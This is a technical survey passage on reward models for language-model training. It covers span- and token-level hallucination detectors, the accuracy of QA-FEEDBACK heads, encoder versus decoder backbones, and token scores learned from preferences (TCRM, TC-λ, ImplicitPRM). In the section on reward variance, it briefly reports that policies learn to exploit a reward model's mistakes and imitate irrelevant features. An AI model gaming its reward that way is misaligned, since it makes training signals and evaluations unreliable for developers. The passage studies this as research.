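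On RAGTruth, span-level F1 usually measures overlap in characters rather than counting whole spans. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) computes precision and recall from the overlap between the characters the model marked and those the annotator marked. A prediction can therefore get partial credit for a span with the wrong boundaries. Marking a few extra words can still lower the score sharply on a short span, because those words can contain more characters than the error itself.

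Response-level F1 measures only whether the model was right that a response contained some error. This is a problem for training. In the third row of the table, the model gets full credit for detecting an error, but a reward based on its labels would penalise five correct tokens and none of the wrong ones.

Results on RAGTruth show how far the two measures can diverge. SOPO-4B is a four-billion-parameter model that reasons in text and then lists the faulty spans, so it has no classification head. Dong and colleagues compared it with LettuceDetect and with OpenAI models from 2025:

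| Model | Span-level F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SOPO-4B | 63.3 | 84.8 |
| Same backbone, supervised training only | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| o3 | 51.8 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 42.9 | not reported |

The first two rows are almost identical at the response level, but SOPO-4B is clearly better at locating errors. GPT-5 scores low because it marks too much text: it covered 71% of the faulty text, but only 31% of what it marked was faulty. LettuceDetect-Large did much better with 396 million parameters and no written reasoning, and it can process 30 to 60 responses a second on one GPU. This speed matters because a reward model has to score every response the policy writes during training. LettuceDetect-Large scored below its average on summaries, with 44.6 compared with 64.4 on question answering, and found only about a third of the faulty text in them.

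Furumai and colleagues report measures that don't depend on a threshold. On RAGTruth's questions, their best detector had a token-level AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong token outscored a randomly chosen correct one 94% of the time. Its average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall, was only 0.59. AUROC looks better because correct tokens are so common that even a small share of them, wrongly scored high, can outnumber the real errors. Average precision is more informative for a reward model because it reflects how many of the penalties would land on correct text. Smoothing raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.59.

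On mathematics, TokenHD's largest version had a token-level F1 of 64 to 69 on solutions with errors. It left 96% to 99% of the tokens in error-free solutions unmarked, which still means 10 to 40 wrongly marked tokens per 1,000. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so these scores measure agreement with two stronger models. Human raters scored the quality of the mathematics labels at 4.63 out of 5.

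### The QA-FEEDBACK heads of 2023

The heads that Wu and colleagues trained were much less accurate than their role in later research might suggest:

| Head | Accuracy | F1 on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, per sub-sentence | 69.6% | 68.5 |
| Factuality, per sentence | 77.8% | 67.5 |
| Completeness, per pair of responses | 70.9% | not applicable |

The factuality head seems the best of the three, but a trivial answer also scores highest on its task. About 68% of its training sentences had no error, so always answering "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on similar data. The same answer would be right only 52% of the time for relevance, and guessing would be right 50% of the time for completeness. The factuality head improved on the trivial answer by about 10 percentage points and the relevance head by about 17. By F1, the factuality head improved more. Marking everything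 as an error would score about 48 on factuality and 65 on relevance, and the relevance head scored barely higher than that.

Wu and colleagues read 20 of the relevance head's mistakes, and all 20 concerned background information. The head rarely labeled a direct answer irrelevant. The mistakes on background information probably occurred because the training labels depended on a human-written reference answer that was not part of the head's input.

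The factuality head often failed on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages instead of copying from them. It did better on errors in direct answers, which were the most damaging, and caught more than 80% of them. These errors were typically an invented fact or the wrong name from a passage, and they made up more than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked.

### Whether a more accurate head trains a better policy

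A more accurate head does not necessarily produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on QA-FEEDBACK. They trained Longformer reward models for 2 to 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these models to train three sizes of the T5 language model with PPO. For all three error types, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones.

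The main weakness of this result is that three reward models, rather than people, rated the policies' answers. Chen and colleagues describe these models as independent and highly accurate, but their accuracies were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, exactly the figures for the heads that Wu and colleagues trained on the same dataset. The reward models were also trained on responses from a T5-large policy, while two of the three policies they rated were smaller models. Wu and colleagues had declined to score ChatGPT's answers with these heads because they might not work on another model's text.

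The shared data does not explain the paradox, however. A judge that shares the errors of the most accurate training heads should give higher scores to the policies those heads trained, but the opposite happened. Selection could be part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues tried many combinations of reward model and training length and picked the best. If the scores are noisy, the top score will usually belong to one of the many moderately accurate reward models rather than the single most accurate one.

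Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but their measurements don't show one consistent mechanism. Compared with the most accurate head, the head that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and steadier rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. The experiment also didn't include a really accurate head. The most accurate factuality head was right 77% of the time, whereas two workers agreed on 92% of sentences. The finding therefore concerns the difference between poor and mediocre heads, in policies with under a billion parameters.

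Later research supports a weaker claim, that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy. These experiments used whole-response scores, so they apply to segment and token heads only by analogy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer the clearest explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, while a policy update also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gives the best response 0.501 and the worst 0.500. Its ranking is perfect, but the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over a policy's likely responses the reward variance, and they prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

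$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

To test this, they treated one strong reward model as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several imitations of it. One imitation kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together. The policy improved much more slowly with this imitation than with others that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement. Accuracy had a negative correlation, partly because the comparison included the squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

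Less accurate reward models had only a temporary advantage. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under these models and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. Accuracy matters more the longer training continues. The variance result also suggests another explanation for the paradox, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A few hundred training steps may change how widely a head spreads its rewards as well as how often it is right. With rewards of +1 and −1, a head that labels nearly every sentence "no error" produces rewards with almost no variance, even if it is usually correct.

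The other evidence is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models on two uses: picking the best of 16 finished responses and training a policy with PPO. In the first, the correlation between accuracy and results was 0.87 across 113 reward models. In the second, which used 17 reward models, poor reward models produced poor policies, but above a modest level of accuracy the policies were all about equally good. Some of the most accurate reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

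How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy it trains also depends on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, and accuracy on another explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required sound reasons. The first correlation was bound to be low because all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%. The second still suggests that some correct verdicts were based on irrelevant features of the text, which a policy can learn to imitate.

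These studies show that accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead, especially if another model wrote the test responses, but they give no reason to prefer an inaccurate head. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that ranked other models' responses well but the policy's own responses badly worked poorly for training that policy. The accuracy of token-level detectors also depends on which model wrote the responses. On one set of mathematics problems, TokenHD's F1 was 65 when the solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, which had also written its training data, and 41 when they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A policy's responses also change during training, so Min and colleagues' result is a reason to retest a head on the policy's latest responses and not only on those the head was trained on.

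## Encoder-only and decoder backbones for long inputs

The heads described so far are small layers, so what they can detect depends largely on the backbone. To check a response against its sources, the backbone has to process the question, the source passages and the whole response together. The passages are often the longest part of the input, since a few Wikipedia passages can be ten times as long as a QA-FEEDBACK answer.

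Early encoder-only models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, accept at most 512 tokens, or about one page according to *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026). Developers worked around the limit by cutting off the end of the input or splitting it into chunks and processing each one separately. Both are risky for a reward model. If the end of the response is missing, any errors there go unscored. If part of a source passage is missing, a true claim that depends on it looks the same as an invented one, and training penalises the true claim.

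Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they built a dataset of errors in computer code for *Beyond Document Grounding*. Correct answers often used functions defined in files outside the input, and a detector could not tell those functions from made-up ones. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions and dropped examples whose answers were too long to leave room for the evidence.

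### The cost of attention

Long inputs require a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which a language model mixes information between positions. In each layer, the model computes a weight for every pair of tokens that can exchange information, then uses the weights to update each token's hidden state. With full attention, each token draws on the whole input, so $n$ tokens need $n^2$ weights. An input of 4,096 tokens needs about 16.8 million weights per layer, and doubling its length quadruples that number. A decoder needs about half as many because each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, but the number still grows quadratically.

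*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) replaces most full self-attention with a sliding window. With a window of 512, each token attends to the 256 tokens on either side. An input of 4,096 tokens then requires 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 million, pairs per layer, an eighth of the number under full attention. With the window size fixed, doubling the input length doubles the number of pairs rather than quadrupling it.

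Information can still travel further than the window, because each layer passes it on by another 256 tokens. In a 12-layer network, it can travel up to 3,072 tokens in either direction. If the question is at the start of a 4,096-token input, it can't influence the hidden states of the last thousand tokens.

Longformer solves this with a few global tokens, which developers choose for each task. A global token attends to the whole input, and every other token attends to it. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues made every question token global. A 30-token question adds about 250,000 pairs (30 × 4,096 × 2), so the total stays close to 2.1 million. They built Longformer by continuing the training of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and it consistently beat RoBERTa on long-document tasks. Its 4,096-token limit made it a sensible choice for Wu and colleagues in 2023, who needed room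 for Wikipedia passages.

ModernBERT, the backbone of LettuceDetect, uses a different compromise. As Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, every third layer has full attention and the others have a window of 128 tokens. Any token can therefore reach any other in a single step, without global tokens chosen by hand. The price is that the full-attention layers still grow with the square of the length. The table gives the average number of pairs per layer, in millions:

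| Input length | Full attention | 512-token window | ModernBERT's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 16.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 8,192 tokens | 67.1 | 4.2 | 23.1 |

By this count, ModernBERT requires more computation than Longformer, but much of its speed comes from engineering. It skips the filler tokens that other models add to make all the inputs in a batch equally long, and it uses FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing the whole grid of weights. Warner and colleagues report that it processes inputs of 8,192 tokens, its maximum, almost twice as fast as earlier encoders. It comes in two sizes, with 149 and 395 million parameters. Both were trained mostly on short sequences, with 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024 and only the last 300 billion in sequences of up to 8,192.

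### Encoders beyond 8,192 tokens

Most newer encoders have kept the same limit of 8,192 tokens. These include *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), released in September, and the encoder in *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding*. Kovács and colleagues also trained a detector at this length on mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a version of ModernBERT extended to 32,768 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the signals the network uses to tell positions apart. In benchmarks on a GPU with 23 gigabytes of memory, the model performed reliably up to about 8,000 tokens. Running the full length with many simultaneous requests takes at least 40 gigabytes. Longer documents are split into chunks that overlap by 128 tokens. This is a problem for a reward model because a claim and the passage that supports it can land in different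 chunks.

Decoders handle long inputs more routinely than encoder-only models. Kovács and colleagues also trained a detector on Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter decoder from Alibaba, with inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. A long report checked against many documents is therefore easier to fit into a decoder, regardless of which design works better on shorter inputs.

### Reading in one direction or both

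Suppose the answer about atmospheric gases continued: "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide. Argon makes up 0.93 per cent of dry air and carbon dioxide 0.04 per cent." The second sentence shows that the first is false. In an encoder, the hidden states for "carbon dioxide" in the first sentence can include information from the figures that follow, so a head can mark those words as wrong. In a decoder, those hidden states contain nothing about the figures, so a head can mark the words only if the backbone learned about argon during pretraining or a source passage earlier in the input covers it. Otherwise the conflict first appears in the hidden states of the second sentence, even though that sentence is true.

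The same thing can happen within a phrase. In the RAGTruth response with the error "highest 75%", a decoder reaches "highest" before the number, when the phrase could still become the correct "highest 25%". A well-trained head should therefore give "highest" a low error score and "75%" a high one. An encoder can mark both, as the annotator did.

Reading direction matters less when the source passages come before the response, because a decoder has read most of the evidence by the time it reaches a claim. It matters most for contradictions and for errors that become clear only after a later word.

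Decoders have the advantage that they can score a response while the policy is still writing it, because later text never changes the hidden states they have already computed. An encoder has to reread everything, since each new word can change every hidden state. Suppose the question and passages total 3,000 tokens and the response has 20 sentences of 50 tokens each. A decoder can score every sentence as it appears by processing about 8 million token pairs per layer. An encoder with full attention needs 16 million to read the finished text once, and about 250 million if it rereads the text after every sentence.

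In ordinary policy training, the reward model scores responses only after they are finished. A decoder can still save computation with GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt, because it can process the question and passages once and reuse the result for every response. With eight responses of 1,000 tokens, a decoder computes attention for about 33 million token pairs per layer. An encoder needs 128 million because it must reprocess the passages with each response, since their hidden states depend on the response that follows. These figures assume networks of equal size, but the encoders developers use are often many times smaller.

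### Evidence from scoring whole texts

Most comparisons of encoders and decoders mix the effect of reading direction with differences in size and training data. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, removed those differences by training Ettin, a family of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same layers and learned from the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. The encoder learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and the decoder learned to predict the next word.

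The encoders did better at classification. In the MNLI test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on this test, higher than the 88.2 scored by the decoder with 400 million. The decoders were better at generating text.

Weller and colleagues also tried to convert decoders into encoders by training them on the fill-in task for up to 50 billion more tokens, but this barely changed the decoders' MNLI scores. They mention a concurrent study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues in which converted decoders did better than pure encoders in nearly all cases. That study used only 100 billion training tokens, and Weller and colleagues suspect that decoder training has an early advantage when data is limited, since the model learns from every token, not just the hidden ones.

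The MNLI task closely resembles checking a claim against a source, but its examples are only a couple of sentences long, and each gets a single label. The result is good evidence that an encoder uses a limited number of parameters better when judging a short text as a whole. It doesn't measure whether the encoder can find the faulty words.

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, tested reading direction within one model. They took Google's Gemma 2 decoders, removed the mask that hides later tokens, and fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a collection of short classification and similarity tasks. The table compares average scores with and without the mask, for two ways of producing the input's score:

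| Model | Reading direction | From the last token | From the average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Both | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Left to right | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Both | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Left to right | 90.4 | 87.5 |

At the last token, reading in both directions gained only half a point. For the larger model, more than half of that gain came from about seven more correct answers on RTE, a test with 277 examples. Developers read whole-response scores at the last token, so the choice of direction hardly matters for those scores in a large model.

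The last column is more relevant to token labels because averaging includes hidden states from the middle of the text. In that column, left-to-right reading lowered the smaller model's score by about five points and the larger model's by about two. A likely reason is that the early hidden states in a decoder lack information that the task needs. A token-level head has to work from those same hidden states. This evidence is indirect because Suganthan and colleagues did not test the models on labeling individual tokens.

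Neither type of backbone is clearly better on longer texts. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trained several backbones to grade school essays and measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The encoders Longformer and ModernBERT scored 0.798 and 0.790, and a Llama decoder with 8 billion parameters scored 0.792. DeBERTa, an encoder limited to 512 tokens, also scored 0.790. The test essays averaged 343 words, so the 512-token limit probably cut little from most of them.

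Ormerod and Kehat still recommend the longer backbones, because a model that processes only the first page of an essay can't properly grade the essay's organisation, even if its grades match human ones. Similarly, if a reward model never processed the end of an output, training wouldn't reward the policy for writing a good ending.

### Encoders as whole-response reward models

Small encoders can also learn preferences, at least in some subjects. For TinyRM, Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, put both responses of a pair into one input, followed by the words "The better option is choice" and a blank, and trained ModernBERT to fill in 0 or 1. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the versions with 400 million parameters were right this often:

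| Model | Reasoning | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, one model per subject | 91.2% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| TinyRM, one model for all subjects | 76.7% | 79.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion parameters | 90.6% | 92.8% | 89.7% |

The specialists nearly matched or beat a model 175 times their size on reasoning and safety, but were well behind on chat. Pan suggests that larger decoders do better on chat because their developers already trained them on conversations. Training on conversational data raised TinyRM's chat score to 83.9%.

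Pan acknowledges that TinyRM has an advantage in this comparison because it processes both responses together, while RewardBench normally has a model score each one separately. Processing responses in pairs is also awkward for policy training. TinyRM picks one of the two responses but doesn't score either, so comparing every pair in a group of eight would require running the model 28 times.

Pan also tried a token-level version, which did worse. But its labels came from whole-response preferences, so every token in the preferred response counted as good and every token in the other as bad, even words that appeared in both. A poor result is unsurprising with such labels and doesn't show that encoders learn poorly from marked errors.

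*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using an encoder's scores to train policies. Its reward model, PrefBERT, is a ModernBERT with 150 million parameters, fine-tuned on 19,000 rated answers. PrefBERT takes a reference answer followed by the policy's answer and outputs a quality score between 0 and 1. Li, Chang and colleagues used this score as the reward in GRPO, and did the same with GRM-Llama-3B, a decoder reward model with 20 times as many parameters.

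GPT-4 graded the resulting policies' answers from 1 to 5. The three-billion-parameter policy averaged 3.59 before training, 3.98 after training with PrefBERT and 3.99 after training with the larger reward model. Training with rewards based on word overlap with the reference lowered its average to 3.37. Li, Chang and colleagues also had people rate the answers, and found that training with the larger reward model had made the policy long-winded. GPT-4 may have scored its answers higher for this.

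PrefBERT compares each response with a reference answer, which is easier than scoring the response alone, as a normal reward model like GRM-Llama-3B must. This requires a good reference answer for every training prompt, and writing one takes people much longer than marking the errors in a response. Where a dataset already includes reference answers, a very small encoder like PrefBERT can supply a useful training signal, although it still gives only one score for the whole response.

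### Evidence from labelling tokens and spans

Results on token labelling differ, and the experiments are less well controlled. In one careful comparison, limited to encoders, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025, *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*) trained a French ModernBERT on the same data as two older designs, then tested all three on marking names in text, a token-labelling task. The DeBERTaV3 model had an F1 of 93.4, while ModernBERT and the RoBERTa model both had 92.0. They attribute DeBERTaV3's result partly to its separate handling of a word's meaning and position.

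ModernBERT's advantages are speed and support for long inputs. Training it on a trillion tokens took 1,300 GPU-hours, while training DeBERTaV3 on 275 billion took about 2,700. Extending the input limit of two French ModernBERTs to 8,192 tokens changed their scores for marking names by less than half a point. Antoun and colleagues also found that ModernBERT was sensitive to the learning rate and sometimes failed to learn a question-answering task at all, problems that could recur when training it as a reward model.

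The most direct comparison of encoders with decoders comes from Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*. The dataset contains 48,741 answers that an AI assistant gave after calling a tool, such as a weather service. Some answers contradict the tool's output, add unsupported details or offer actions that no available tool can perform, and the dataset marks those spans. Ivanov and colleagues trained four models on it:

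| Backbone | Design | Parameters | Span-level F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 150 million | 65.5 | 94.6 |
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder | 400 million | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Decoder | 0.8 billion | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Decoder | 2 billion | 79.0 | 95.4 |

All four models could tell whether an answer contained an error, but the decoders were more than 10 points better at locating it. This seems to contradict the argument that reading in both directions helps with labelling, but the decoders were also larger and newer, which could explain the gap. Size alone is a doubtful explanation because the larger encoder did slightly worse than the smaller one.

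The output format also differed. The encoders labelled each token, while the decoders read the whole answer and then listed the faulty phrases. A decoder used this way has seen the later text before it names any error, so reading left to right is much less of a handicap. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the same format would suit encoder-decoder models such as T5, in which one network reads the input in both directions and another writes the output, but they report results only for decoders.

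The scoring rule probably widened the gap further. A predicted span counted only if its overlap with the marked span was at least 75% of the two spans combined. If a token classifier misses the fifth token of a ten-token error, its prediction splits into spans of four and five tokens, and it gets no credit for either. A reward based on the same labels would still penalise nine of the ten faulty tokens. A decoder that copies out the whole phrase avoids this problem.

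Results with a more lenient scoring rule support this explanation. When Dong and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping characters on RAGTruth, LettuceDetect-Large did about as well as a supervised decoder with ten times as many parameters. Training data matters too. Ivanov and colleagues tested LettuceDetect-Large on ToolHACE without further training, along with a Qwen3.5-2B that had also been trained on RAGTruth. Both had a span-level F1 of about 44, even under the strict rule. On two other outside datasets, the decoder scored far higher.

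Kovács and colleagues' decoder detector shows the effect of training data even more clearly. It had a span-level F1 of 0.60 on errors in code, compared with 0.17 for LettuceDetect-Large, which was trained only on ordinary text. Because of this difference in training, the comparison is weak evidence about the two designs.

TokenHD, the detector for errors in mathematics, shows that a decoder can also score every token. Min and colleagues built it on Qwen3 decoders of four sizes, and even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 of 61 to 65. They didn't train an encoder on the same data.

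None of these experiments puts the same token-level head on a matched encoder and decoder. The Ettin pairs would make that comparison fairly easy, and part of the work is already done, since *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) mentions versions of LettuceDetect built on small Ettin encoders. Until someone trains the matching decoders, the encoder's advantage at labelling tokens remains a plausible inference from how the two designs work.

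### Knowledge that the input doesn't contain

The case for a large decoder is strongest when developers supply no source passages. To mark "carbon dioxide" as an error in the original three-sentence answer, a backbone must have stored the fact that argon is more common, and small networks store few such facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Ettin decoders were given no source passages and scored 2.6 with 17 million parameters, 11.2 with 150 million, 18.3 with 400 million and 29.3 with 1 billion. The encoders did much worse, but the test required them to write out answers, which they are not built to do, so it may underestimate how many facts they store.

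Decoders are also available in far larger sizes. Weller and colleagues expect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would probably beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that lead the classification and retrieval rankings, but they note a lack of large encoders. Their own largest encoder has 1 billion parameters.

Adding parameters improves some aspects of performance more than others. TokenHD also works without source passages, although checking mathematics depends more on reasoning than on remembered facts. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its F1 on faulty solutions by only one to five points. Training made a much bigger difference, since the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 46 to 49, well below the smallest model after training. The larger size did reduce false alarms. In solutions without errors, the smallest version wrongly marked 5% to 11% of the tokens and the largest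 1% to 4%. This may be the more valuable gain for a reward model, since BALTO's policy became much worse when training penalised correct text.

A decoder may also suit the policy better. *RewardBench 2* found that some accurate reward models trained policies badly when the two came from different model families. Policies are usually decoders, so a reward model from the same family will generally be a decoder too.

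If the input includes the relevant passages, the backbone needs less stored knowledge, and an encoder like LettuceDetect's can check a response with a fraction of the compute a large decoder needs. Removing the causal mask from a large decoder, as Suganthan and colleagues did with Gemma, might combine extensive knowledge with bidirectional attention. They tested this only on tasks with one label or score per input, so its value for token labels is unknown.

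## Token scores learned from whole-response preferences

Responses with marked errors are much scarcer than comparisons of whole responses. Workers marked errors in about 3,350 answers for QA-FEEDBACK, whereas Nikulkov trained and tested his reward models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. A preference pair doesn't show which words made one response better, so any method that derives token scores from it must make an assumption. Some researchers assume that the score at each token should predict the final score. Others assume that the scores of a response's parts add up or average to the score of the whole response, or that a trained reward model's internal computations indicate which tokens mattered.

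### Predicting the final score at every token

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM, April 2026), gives a target to the outputs before the last token, which standard training ignores:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = E[\,r(x, y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\,]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the complete response and $y_{0..k}$ is the response up to token $k$. The right-hand side is a conditional expectation, the average final score over all the ways the response could continue after token $k$. Decoders suit this target because they process tokens from left to right.

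TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two penalties for each response. With $r_k$ for the output at token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - \text{sg}[r_K])^2 \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k])^2$$

The lookahead penalty compares every intermediate score with the final one, and the smoothness penalty compares neighbouring scores. The symbol sg means "stop-gradient", which tells training to treat the number in brackets as fixed, so each penalty moves only the earlier score, toward the later one.

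The penalties train the decoder to output a conditional expectation because they use squared error. Suppose ten training responses share an opening, and six end with a score of 0.9 and four with 0.2. A decoder that has processed only the opening must output one number, $c$, for all ten. The average squared error is the variance of the final scores plus $(c - 0.62)^2$, where 0.62 is their mean. The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the best output is 0.62. With absolute error, the best output would be the median, 0.9. Long openings rarely repeat word for word, so in practice the network has to generalise from similar ones.

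The smoothness penalty produces the same result one token at a time. It moves the score just before the end toward the average of the final scores that can follow, the score before that toward the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. Each average is weighted by how likely each continuation is, so the average of averages equals the overall average. This argument depends on the stop-gradient, because without it the penalty would also pull each score toward the previous one, and the score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next score.

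Both penalties have to be weak. For a Llama 3.1 backbone with 8 billion parameters, a lookahead weight of 0.01 raised accuracy at the midpoint of responses from 53.4% to 77.9% and left final accuracy unchanged at about 93%. In Nikulkov's tables, a weight of 1 lowered final accuracy to 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. He writes that the stop-gradient protects final accuracy, so either the captions are swapped or this benefit is doubtful. At the low weight he chose for the main experiments, the stop-gradient made almost no difference.

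These penalties match the two standard ways of training PPO's value model, which learns either from the actual outcome or from its own next prediction. A TCRM can therefore also serve as the value model, and Nikulkov used it that way.

Once the intermediate scores are meaningful, a token's contribution is the difference between adjacent scores:

$$d_k = r_k - r_{k-1}$$

If the score is 0.60 before a token and 0.45 after it, the token contributed −0.15. The contributions add up to the final score because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Nikulkov sets the score of an empty response to zero, so the first token's contribution also includes any part of the score that comes from the prompt.

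In his main demonstration, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The standard reward model's score fluctuates throughout the answer. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct. In another answer, which lists eleven numbers, TCRM's score drops when the list continues past the tenth.

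### Comparison with TC-λ and ImplicitPRM

Nikulkov compared TCRM with two other ways to get token scores without token labels. One is TC-λ, which Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, developed for classifying a text before it is complete, for instance predicting from the first few words whether a film review is positive. The obvious method is to use the final label as the target at every token, but that target is noisy early on because the same opening can lead to either label. TC-λ mixes the label with the classifier's own later predictions:

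$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\, p_{t+k}$$

Here $z_t$ is the target at token $t$, $T$ is the length of the text, $\delta_y$ is the true label and $p_{t+k}$ is the prediction $k$ tokens later. With λ = 1 the target is the label, and with λ = 0 it is the next prediction, except at the last token, where the target is always the label.

Later predictions help because they pool evidence from different texts. If hundreds of reviews with different openings go on to praise the acting, the prediction at that point draws on all of them, which improves the target for each opening. Maystre and colleagues analyze an artificial process that moves at random through layers of $W$ states. They show that, with enough data, learning from the next prediction makes the squared error of the earliest predictions $W$ times smaller than learning from the label alone does.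 They note that the theory doesn't strictly apply to large language models.

Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preference pairs by adding it to the Bradley-Terry loss with λ = 0.95, so the target extends about 19 tokens ahead on average. TCRM's lookahead penalty ties every token directly to the final score, no matter how far the token is from the end.

The other method is ImplicitPRM. The version in this comparison uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs by making preferred responses more likely relative to a frozen reference model. A token's score is then

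$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If training raises the probability of "argon" at some position from 0.3 to 0.6, the token gets a positive score.

The table shows how often each method ranked the better response higher using only the first half of both responses:

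| Backbone | Standard | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 48.0% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 52.3% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 50.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52.0% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.1% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.1% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
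| Qwen3, 32 billion | 60.1% | 78.3% | not reported | 88.9% |

On the largest backbone, TCRM raised midpoint accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%. Nikulkov's summary gives the starting accuracy as about 50%, which fits the smaller backbones but not this one. ImplicitPRM did best on three of the four smallest Qwen3 backbones, but its accuracy on complete responses was 6 to 11 points below the standard model's, while TCRM and TC-λ stayed within a point of the standard model.

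High midpoint accuracy doesn't show that a reward model can locate errors, because the model could predict the winner from the response's careful style without detecting any mistakes. TCRM's 88.9% at the midpoint is also close to its 93.6% on complete responses, which suggests that the first half is enough to identify the winner of most pairs in this dataset. A Llama-based TCRM trained on the same data scored 84.6% at the midpoint on held-out pairs, but only 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless pairs. Its accuracy on complete responses fell similarly, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%.

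Nikulkov also checked whether the scores were true conditional expectations and found that they were only approximately so. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the model wasn't using all the information it had. The end-of-text marker often caused a large jump, because until then the response could still have added a mistake or a correct point. Scoring each token by the change in score from the previous token would assign that jump to a token with no content.

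ProcessBench is a better test of location. It contains step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and a model must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The score is an F1 that combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions:

| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Each step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | Each step | 73.5 |
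| TCRM, 8 billion, mathematics data | Final answer | 44.9 |
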